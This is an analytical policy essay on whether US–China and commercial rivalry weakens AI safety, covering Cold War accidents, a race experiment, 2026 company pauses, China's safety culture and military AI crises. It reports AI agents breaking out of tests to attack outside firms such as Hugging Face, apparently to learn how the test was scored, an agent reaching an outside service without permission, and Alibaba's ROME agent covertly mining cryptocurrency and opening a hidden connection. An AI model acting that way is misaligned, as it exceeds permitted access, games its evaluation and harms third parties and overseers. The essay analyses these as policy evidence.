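Stafford and colleagues cite several escapes of infectious pathogens as an example of the risks that the superpowers took in the Cold War. Rivalry explains why the Soviet Union was growing the pathogens, but not necessarily why they escaped.

So none of these cases shows both a clear cut in safety and pressure from a rival state. Two Cold War accidents that Scharre does not use might fill the gap. The Nedelin disaster of October 1960 is probably the best single example of a state cutting corners on safety to catch up with another. A fuelled Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad while crews were working around it, killing dozens of people. Among them was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the rocket forces, who had been pressing for an early launch. Moscow badly wanted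 a missile that could match America's, although the approaching anniversary of the 1917 revolution added to the hurry. The Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three American astronauts during the race to the Moon, is a less clear example. It broke out in a rehearsal that NASA had not considered dangerous because the rocket held no fuel, so NASA seems to have overlooked the hazard as much as accepted it.

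One example can show that competition sometimes weakens safety, but not that it usually does. Armed forces have many accidents even when they are not racing a rival. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the services, and Scharre calls this business as usual. To attribute accidents to rivalry, researchers would need to know how many more happen when a rival is close.

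Submarines offer a rough comparison. The American and Soviet fleets competed for decades, but Scharre notes that the US submarine force has an extremely low accident rate, which he credits to rigorous procedures, while the Soviet and later Russian force has a much higher one. Both faced the same rivalry, so something else must explain much of the difference. A defender of the race argument could reply that the Soviet navy was behind for much of that time, and that in some of the models the side that is behind takes more risks. Even so, the American procedures show that a navy can maintain demanding safety standards while competing with a dangerous enemy.

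In *Machine Failing* (2024), the study that includes the Dhahran case, Ding traces software's part in several military accidents to choices by procurement officials and defence contractors. They developed the systems in a way that made the eventual users likely to fail. If he is right, soldiers would face much the same danger from badly procured software even without competition from China.

For military AI, Scharre relied mostly on what officials said. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, wrote that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". A RAND assessment in 2019 had found the Pentagon's methods for testing AI "nowhere close to ensuring" its performance and safety. But this doesn't show that competition led the Pentagon to skip tests, because an organisation in no hurry would also have lacked mature methods. And in May 2021 the Deputy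 Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, ordered the Pentagon to set up a framework for testing AI systems and monitoring them in use, so the department was adding a safeguard despite the competition.

### An experiment with volunteers

Researchers can't rerun history without the rival, but they can hold the rules of a race constant in an experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each volunteer played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development, knowing the other's previous choice and both players' progress.

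Safe development moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a rival who played Safe and 2 against one who played Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

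Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which could wipe out their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% risk.

Suppose that each player makes the same choice in every round. The rules then give a player these average earnings:

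| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two players who choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who choose Safe. At the higher risks, each player does best by matching the rival's choice. Both would prefer that they both choose Safe, but each needs some assurance that the other will, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

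Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people with a greater taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to choose Unsafe more often, but taste for risk didn't predict the choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%.

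They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round because players had nothing yet to react to. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the fullest version of their analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time.

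The result for being ahead or behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds instead rose with their lead. Nobody had predicted these patterns in advance, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the coefficients describe only associations, because each choice depends on what both players have done before.

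The imitation result is more robust, but the rules rewarded imitation in the two groups with higher risk, so it may show little more than that people can recognise a rewarded strategy. To explain the behaviour, the researchers simulated a population of players who tend to copy more successful strategies. Constant recklessness did best in the simulation when the risk was low, and starting safely and then copying the rival did best when the risk was 90%. The simulation matched the volunteers' choices best when it included a good deal of random behaviour.

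Every participant had a rival. The lack of a comparison group that played alone is a serious gap, because nobody can tell how many Unsafe choices rivalry caused. Unsafe paid more in every round even without counting the prize, so a player with no opponent might also have chosen it often.

Applying the results to states is harder still. Volunteers risked only their own winnings, and those who played safe and lost kept what they had earned. A state that held back could still be harmed if the winner's system caused a disaster that hit both countries. This shared danger could make governments more careful than the volunteers, since the harm would be enormous and would reach their own citizens whoever caused it. It could also make them less careful, because some of the harm would fall on foreigners and one side's caution could not remove the danger created by the other. The experiment cannot show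 which effect is stronger. The volunteers also knew the exact odds and could not negotiate, while governments have to guess the odds but can talk to each other.

A better test would include people who played alone and a setback that wiped out both players' earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that theirs had neither. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, though the paper plainly reports its failed predictions.

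### What AI companies did in 2026

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to skimp on safety and security. He says this is already visible among companies. A company that skimps today may release a flawed consumer product, but doing the same with more capable systems could lead to a catastrophic security failure.

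Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits his description well. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as CNAS explained in its primer on AI catastrophes, ties safety and security standards to how much catastrophic harm a model could do. Semafor reported that month that a new version had dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now follows the same reasoning as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who decides how cautious to be based on the size of the lead.

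In this case Anthropic removed a safeguard, partly because of rivalry. The condition does not require the competitor to be Chinese, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. The safeguard was also a promise about the future, so nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept it.

The summer's accidents are harder to attribute to competition. In July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find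 out how the test was scored. OpenAI also published a technical report that month. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that the company said it had set up wrongly.

These were accidents, since neither company wanted its models to attack anyone. If METR is right, the Hugging Face attack also resembles the reward hacking that researchers had seen in the laboratory for years, on a much larger scale and outside the laboratory. Both companies failed to contain systems that they knew might be dangerous. But the failures happened while they were testing for danger, which a company that put speed first might have skipped.

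Haste may have made the containment worse, since people who set up tests quickly make more mistakes, and stronger isolation takes time and money. But an account of what went wrong doesn't by itself show why nobody prevented it. Error is the simpler explanation, and blaming competition would require evidence that staff asked for more time or better isolation and were refused, as the engineers were before the Challenger launch.

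OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. These pauses count against the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that no one can risk stopping. OpenAI announced in August that it had halted part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, only months after dropping its pledge to pause.

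OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run reached an outside service without permission. It said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. The decision was costly because it kept a model that was ready for sale off the market while competitors remained free to release theirs.

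OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for this restraint. By September several state attorneys general were investigating it over the Hugging Face attack, and some members of Congress wanted hearings. A second attack on an outside company could have done OpenAI more harm than a month's delay. Its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had also just gone on sale. But even if OpenAI acted purely out of self-interest, the pressure to compete did not outweigh its other fears.

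The pauses are also limited evidence of safety. The companies stopped after their models had caused harm or exceeded the limits set for them, and the August pauses were short. Neither company adopted a formal pause despite calls for one, though Anthropic said that the world would benefit from "coordinated pacing as soon as possible" and OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordinating to slow down. The companies were willing to stop for a few weeks to repair a known fault but wanted their rivals to join them before slowing down for longer, much as the assurance models predict. This suggests that competition discourages precautions against dangers that haven't yet appeared more than it discourages emergency repairs.

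### China as the reason

The clearest statement linking American policy to China came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 8 September 2026. Dismissing the idea of a pause, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He gave China's expected behaviour as the reason for not slowing down, which is almost exactly the logic of the race models.

Still, Bessent was declining to add a safeguard rather than removing one, and his government acted more cautiously during the same months than he spoke. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for frontier models. Washington used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese models that anyone can download, after American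 technology companies objected to restrictions on them. American models therefore faced tighter limits in the United States than Chinese ones did, which suggests that losing to China was not the government's overriding fear.

Some critics doubt that American companies' stated concern about China is their real motive. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in the Quincy Institute's online magazine, argues that technology firms exploit fear of China to block safety checks they find annoying. It points to the 2021 report of a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which warned that America would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that AI companies and some safety organisations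 have taken it upon themselves to decide how much risk society should bear, and that a supposed arms race and speculative fears of extinction have skewed their judgment. The paper contrasts this with the Cold War. The rivalry then was at least as bitter as today's, but analysts drew up limits on acceptable risk for nuclear systems, and those limits still guide the evaluation of dangerous technology.

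If fear of China drives American haste, as Bessent's account suggests, a credible promise of restraint from Beijing should make Washington and the companies more willing to slow down. If that fear is a pretext, as the critics argue, companies would find another reason to keep going, because they would still have American competitors. No such promise has been available to test these predictions. Bessent's reasoning assumed that China would not cooperate. The Center for American Progress notes that, on a hopeful reading, Chinese cooperation could change the American position, while on a gloomier one that position would stay the same.

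Present evidence that competition weakens safety is stronger for commercial rivalry than for US–China rivalry. Commercial rivalry contributed to the 737 MAX crashes and to the weakening of Anthropic's policy, while the summer's break-ins look mostly like failures of containment. US–China rivalry has mainly served as an argument against new restraints. That could matter a great deal, because a government that won't slow its companies leaves them to race each other. The two pressures may also reinforce each other, because American and Chinese firms increasingly compete for the same customers, much as Boeing and Airbus do.

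Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, questions whether speed is the problem. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten that period and give both sides a clearer picture. The collection's editors point out that this depends on whether competition leaves room for openness. The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing accidents, although Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The US government kept its rules for releasing models secret.

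The Osprey investigators had the original test plan, so they could count the missing tests and link them to the schedule. Inspectors with access to an AI company's plans could get better evidence in the same way. For each major model, they could count the safety tests that staff proposed and those they ran, then find out who cancelled the rest and which competitor, if any, those people were worried about.

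## Is China more prone to AI accidents than the United States?

The pressure to compete may do more damage in one country than in the other. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who both worked at CNAS, argued that China is the more dangerous place. Drexel later developed the argument in two CNAS reports.

Drexel and Kelley begin with Chernobyl. During the Cold War people mostly feared the arms race, but the period's worst nuclear catastrophe happened in 1986 at an obscure power station in Ukraine. A flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes released 400 times the radiation of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet authorities' bungled response made matters worse. Drexel and Kelley think US–China rivalry could produce a similar surprise, in which an ordinary safety failure in an authoritarian state does more harm than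 the weapons that most people worry about.

They attribute the pressure for speed to the Chinese state, which wants the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and puts tens of billions of dollars a year into the industry. They add that a challenger usually takes more risks than an established power because it is behind. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, this holds only if the challenger is both hostile and fairly capable.

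Chinese officials have a reason to hide accidents, because they can lose their posts for reporting bad news. Censorship then keeps the country from learning from those accidents. In the United States, state legislators were working on new safety rules within months of the February 2023 train derailment that sent toxic chemicals over East Palestine, Ohio. Drexel and Kelley argue that the Chinese public seldom hears enough about an accident to demand change, so careless businesses rarely answer for their mistakes. They call this "disaster amnesia".

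Drexel and Kelley trace Chinese enthusiasm for AI to censorship. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly 80% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, however, Kelley said that optimism alone would not make China dangerous and that she worried more about its causes, including a loose safety culture.

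The essay's main Chinese cases are these.

| Case | Drexel and Kelley's account | How close it is to an AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 | Mao's rush to industrialise, and officials' concealment of the early signs, led to a famine that killed about 30 million people | Distant; the government itself ordered the policy |
| Infected blood, 1990s | Local officials suppressed reports for years while at least a million people contracted HIV, and many of those officials won promotion | Close on concealment, but no new technology |
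| Satellite launch, 1996 | China hurried into the commercial launch market, and a rocket hit a town | Close; new technology under commercial pressure |
| SARS, 2002 | The government hid the outbreak for about four months, and 774 people died worldwide | Close on concealment of a danger that crosses borders |
| Wenzhou train collision, 2011 | Officials buried the wreckage and promised reforms that did little for safety | Close; a failure in a complex technical system |
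| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | The scientist He Jiankui altered human embryos in secret and expected praise | Distant; one man's deliberate experiment |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Seven million people left Wuhan before Beijing acknowledged that the virus spread between humans | Close on concealment |

These cases can't show that technology fails more often in China than in America, because Drexel and Kelley chose them for being disasters. Most of them are about what officials did after something had gone wrong, so they give more support to the claim that an accident in China is more likely to grow into a catastrophe, and less to the claim that accidents are more likely to start there.

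Chinese aviation does not fit the amnesia argument well. China's airlines had a poor safety record in the 1990s but had no fatal airliner crashes between August 2010 and March 2022. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator did. The railways also lowered the top speed of their trains after the Wenzhou crash. Yet when a China Eastern jet crashed in 2022, killing 132 people, the regulator withheld its findings and later cited national security as the reason. It seems that Chinese specialists can learn from accidents even when the public hears very little about them. It is less certain that they could do so with AI, because aviation has had international safety standards for decades and AI has almost none.

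Official secrecy would also matter more in some AI accidents than in others. Delaying disclosure by several weeks could be disastrous if a faulty model had helped somebody make a pathogen or was copying itself between computers, but it would make little difference to a market crash that is over in minutes.

### From watching China to outcompeting it

In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis*, Drexel and Withers called the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the problem. They gave three of the same reasons: the Communist Party's push for speed, its record of handling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. They advised Washington to plan for AI catastrophes abroad that might reach the United States.

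Drexel drew a more combative conclusion in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He considered three ways the two powers can affect catastrophic risk: diplomatic agreements, industry forums and the safety cultures of their own developers. He thought China's "deficient safety culture" was probably the greatest source of danger, despite its government's regulations, and that spreading American AI around the world might therefore do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. He also warned that many developing countries suspect American talk of existential risk is an excuse to hold them back, and that Beijing encourages this suspicion.

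In 2023 Drexel and Kelley recommended global safety standards, monitoring of advanced AI laboratories for safety problems, and contingency plans for accidents that cross borders. By 2025 Drexel wanted the United States to talk less about risk abroad and extend its lead as far as possible, because he expected near-equal capabilities to set off a race to the bottom. He still recommended diplomacy on AI safety, but conducted more discreetly. He rated the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", the highest rating among the four areas he studied.

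This conclusion depends heavily on the comparison of safety cultures. If American companies were no more careful than Chinese ones, replacing Chinese models with American ones would not prevent accidents. The comparison would also weaken if the United States lowered its own safety standards to stay ahead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes the related argument that adopting AI faster at lower safety thresholds may itself put the American military at a disadvantage against China.

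### What Beijing checks before release

China, unlike the United States, requires companies to submit documentation to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment before they offer an AI product to the Chinese public. This appears to count against Drexel and Kelley's argument, but they wrote in 2023 that much of Beijing's AI legislation aims only to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western ones.

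The content of the tests largely supports them. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), another CNAS report, calls the system "an instrument of political control". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, found violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the safety standard's list of risks. One set of sample questions tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Some of the other risks on the list match international standards, but passing the tests mainly shows that a model avoids forbidden subjects. It doesn't show whether an agent would break out of a test environment.

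The procedure still matters for accidents, because a regulator that can already keep a model off the market could add tests for dangerous behaviour without first needing new powers. Chinese officials have been moving in this direction, at least in their public statements. China's 2024 AI safety framework warned that AI might one day replicate itself and try to seize control from humans, and its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan covers AI security incidents. Xi Jinping has spoken of the danger of losing control of the technology, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

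Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a more detailed proposal from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the regulator. Under the proposal, countries would agree on emergency protocols under which developers suspend risky experiments and stop deploying a model once somebody identifies a catastrophic risk. Concordia thought the proposal could influence the regulator's views.

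Economic worries can outweigh safety concerns. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which policy shifts between control and growth, depending on how advanced China thinks its technology is and how its economy is doing. If this is right, Chinese safety rules may loosen when Beijing feels that it is behind, as the race argument would predict.

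### Are the Chinese experts sincere?

Kelley said in the interview that few people in China were speaking out about AI's dangers. She asked of Beijing's support for international standards, "Is it all for show?" Drexel thought the Chinese writers who discussed AI safety before ChatGPT seemed peripheral.

The experts are no longer peripheral. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of the association, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese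 documents and media reports. Singer and colleagues believe these figures are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and they took a speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership.

CnAISDA, however, mainly represents China abroad rather than doing the work of a safety institute. It is a network of existing institutions with an ambiguous relationship to the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test companies' models itself. Several of its members do, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of those tests sometimes unclear. They suspect that the government supports CnAISDA largely to gain a place in international discussions. One member, a research centre for industrial development with little connection to AI, may have been included to argue for growth.

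*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, offers a reason not to dismiss such researchers' statements as propaganda. Most of the statements it collects were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to audiences with no foreigners present, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. The essay acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety for prestige, and that few would openly contradict the Party.

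Two of the three researchers run state-backed laboratories, so their spending can be compared with their words:

- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the angle of the line on a graph. His laboratory is one of China's most active in safety research.
- Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and has said that China should invest as much in handling risks as in development. His academy has produced little safety research.

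Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University separates accidents from misuse, much as CSET does. To prevent accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation, supervision from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

### Does the concern reach the companies?

Drexel and Kelley's argument is ultimately about the people who build and release AI, and the evidence about this group supports it more strongly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of discussions around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Regulators were still focused more on politically sensitive content than on catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control.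 Several people blamed American limits on computing power for leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing, a complaint that also serves China's interest in getting the limits lifted. Drexel, by contrast, sees chip controls as a safety measure.

Chinese organisations do test AI models for more serious dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, and its findings resembled those of Western laboratories, according to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China #26* that a major state-backed testing institution had expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks, and that China's main AI standards body had set up a working group on safety. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had invited companies to register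 for its 2026 safety assessments. Concordia also runs a risk-monitoring platform and announced in *AI Safety in China* (2026) that several models had crossed a "key threshold". None of this shows that a Chinese company has delayed or changed a model because of such a test.

The spread of OpenClaw in the spring of 2026 is a small test of the argument. OpenClaw is free software that lets an AI model carry out everyday tasks for a user. According to Remler, millions of people in China connected it to Chinese models, and every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days. This is the enthusiasm and haste that Drexel and Kelley described. But several agencies warned of the dangers instead of hiding them, Concordia reports, and officials set standards for agents and assessed the cloud platforms that ran them. The episode reveals less about how Beijing would handle an accident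 at a favoured Chinese company, because it is easier to warn the public about foreign software than to admit a failure of one's own.

Comparisons between AI companies don't show a consistent divide between countries. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic and failed three companies: DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was "a global problem, not a regional one". The grades depend partly on openness, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. But Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. That finding concerns resistance to attack, but a developer that neglects protection against attacks may well neglect accident prevention too.

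Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often have no authority over them, while the officials who have that authority cannot evaluate a frontier model. Many American agencies are involved, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or making decisions about their release.

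### The danger of being first

Drexel and Kelley accepted part of the opposite case, writing that the United States, as the pioneer of new AI capabilities, "confronts a high risk of costly failures". The company with the most capable model is the first to encounter what it can do, and has no one else's mistakes to learn from. The best-documented accidents of 2026 were break-ins by models that two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were testing.

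Chinese developers can read the American accounts and fix the same weakness before their own models are capable enough to exploit it, but they may not have long. Remler notes that Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. Drexel and Kelley argue that being behind offers little protection, since a company can copy an advanced model or alter it in ways that bring out dangerous abilities and remove its safeguards. Many Chinese models are free to download, so their developers cannot recall them if a fault appears later.

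The answer may therefore depend on the kind of accident. Loss of control over a model with new abilities is more likely to happen first in the United States, because most such models first appear there. China may be more exposed to accidents from deploying existing AI too widely and too quickly. Its AI Plus initiative, launched by the State Council in 2025, aims to spread AI through the government and the whole economy. Neither judgement is based on a count of accidents, and no reliable count exists.

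### What silence from China can tell us

American companies have reported more serious accidents than Chinese companies, but the number of reports depends on how many accidents companies disclose as well as how many they have. In a hypothetical year, American companies might have 10 accidents and disclose 8, while Chinese companies have 20 and disclose 1. Judging by reports alone, American companies would seem eight times as accident-prone, although they had half as many accidents. Nobody knows what share of accidents is disclosed in each country, so the counts can't be corrected for this difference.

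The share of accidents that become public is probably higher in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own failures, METR investigated the largest one, and journalists could pursue the story. Remler argues that the most rigorous research has looked almost exclusively at American developers, which exaggerates their risks and gives Chinese developers "a free pass". By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late. He wants an assessment published within 72 hours of each release.

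Chinese companies do disclose some incidents. Researchers connected with Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had started mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to, and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The Chinese government may also know more than it publishes. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but not to the public.

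The lack of reports does not prove concealment either. Drexel and Kelley predict both that accidents will happen in China and that officials will hide them, so their theory is consistent with a year of few reported accidents or many. Testing it requires accidents or faults that Beijing cannot hide. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a foreign company, the victim could report it, as Hugging Face did. Outsiders can also download many Chinese models and test them without anyone's permission, which they cannot do with the leading American ones. But they cannot see how well a Chinese laboratory contains a model it has not yet released.

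## How could a failure of military AI start or widen a conflict?

A faulty weapon can do harm beyond the shot itself, because the country it hits may believe the attack was deliberate. No war is known to have begun with an AI failure, but CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that American forces came close to a clash with China in the spring of 2026. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report, for which the military had used AI, warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

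*How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an Indian Express article retelling a CNN story, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details of a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which spread through the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The sources were anonymous, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. The boarding was prevented because officials still had time to check the report.

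### An invented incident at sea

Suppose the US Navy has sent an armed, uncrewed vessel to patrol near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. A Chinese coast guard ship turns sharply towards it to avoid a fishing boat. The vessel's software mistakes the ship for an attacker and opens fire, killing two sailors. The radio link is down, so the operators can't call the vessel back. Chinese commanders have minutes to decide whether Washington ordered the attack. Their own AI system connects the shooting with American flights that morning and rates a larger attack as likely. They fire a missile at a nearby American warship, and American satellites detect the launch. The scenario is equally plausible with the two countries reversed.

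*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a crisis set off by a military AI failure into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, software makes a mistake (initiation), a shot is fired (action), people die (effect) and China launches a missile (response). The response can set off another round, especially if it also relies on AI. Sisson, who works at Brookings, wrote the paper with three other participants in the think tank's unofficial talks with Tsinghua University's CISS.

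The causes of a failure may arise before a military AI system is deployed. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that the pressure to cut testing short is strongest just before and during a war, though armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Good training data is also hard to find for rare events such as a real attack.

In Arnold and Toner's terms, the misreading of the coast guard ship is a robustness failure. Horowitz and Scharre worry just as much about a machine that does exactly what its programmers intended. A human captain given an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can judge when to hold fire. An autonomous vessel follows rules written in advance, so its commanders give up that discretion before the crisis starts. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system understood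 such broad guidance. Today's language models handle it much better, but they can also invent facts, as the chatbot did with the nuclear cargo.

A military AI system could fire without anyone approving the shot. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) pointed out that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but that some shipboard defence systems did not. An autonomous vessel that lost radio contact could also keep fighting through a ceasefire, since armed forces want autonomy partly so that vessels can carry on without a radio link. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which troops fought after a peace treaty because news reached them too slowly.

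The Chinese commanders must then work out whether the shooting was deliberate. This moment most concerns Xiao Qian, who argues in *Beyond the AI Race*, a 2026 CISS essay, that AI failures may be hard to tell from deliberate acts, so that "what is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent". The speed of AI systems leaves less time to find out which it was, and governments that distrust each other will tend to assume it was deliberate.

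Horowitz and Scharre see the same ambiguity about whether an action was intended, but note that it isn't new, because a government can't be sure that a rival's human captain followed orders either. They cite incidents involving drones in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, none of which started a war. But people forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the death of a sailor. Ambiguity might even help if Washington blamed the software and Beijing chose to accept the excuse, though Beijing would need a reason to believe it. An article in Lawfare observes that it is easier to lie about a technology that leaves little evidence of what its owner planned.

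### Trusting the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. It affects the Chinese officers in the incident, who accept their system's warning of a larger attack, and it affected the Americans in the real case who passed on the report about the ship. CNN's sources said younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. American officials said the government had no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

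Defense One (2026) describes two recent studies. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a chatbot's flattery gives users false confidence and keeps them attached to their existing opinions. An officer who already suspected an American attack could be easy to convince that one was under way. Neither finding comes from a military crisis, though. Officers who know that a mistake could start a war may check more carefully than ordinary users, or they may have no time to check.

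Training helps only if it gives people a reason and a chance to disagree with the machine's output. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to Sisson's paper, warns that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight. Requiring an officer's approval would not interrupt the chain of events if the officer always gave it.

### The five CNAS pathways

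In CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, name five "pathways" by which military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict or nuclear threats between the two countries. An incident involving military AI could play a part in all five, though not all of them require a system to fail.

| Pathway | Where it appears in the incident |
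|---|---|
| Improved capabilities that together give China a military edge | In the background; stronger forces could make Beijing readier to fire back |
| Decision-making and information | The AI system's warning of a larger attack |
| Uncrewed autonomous systems | The vessel that opens fire |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | The sensors that misread the ship, and the satellites that detect the missile |
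| Command, control and communications | The lost radio link, and later any nuclear alert |

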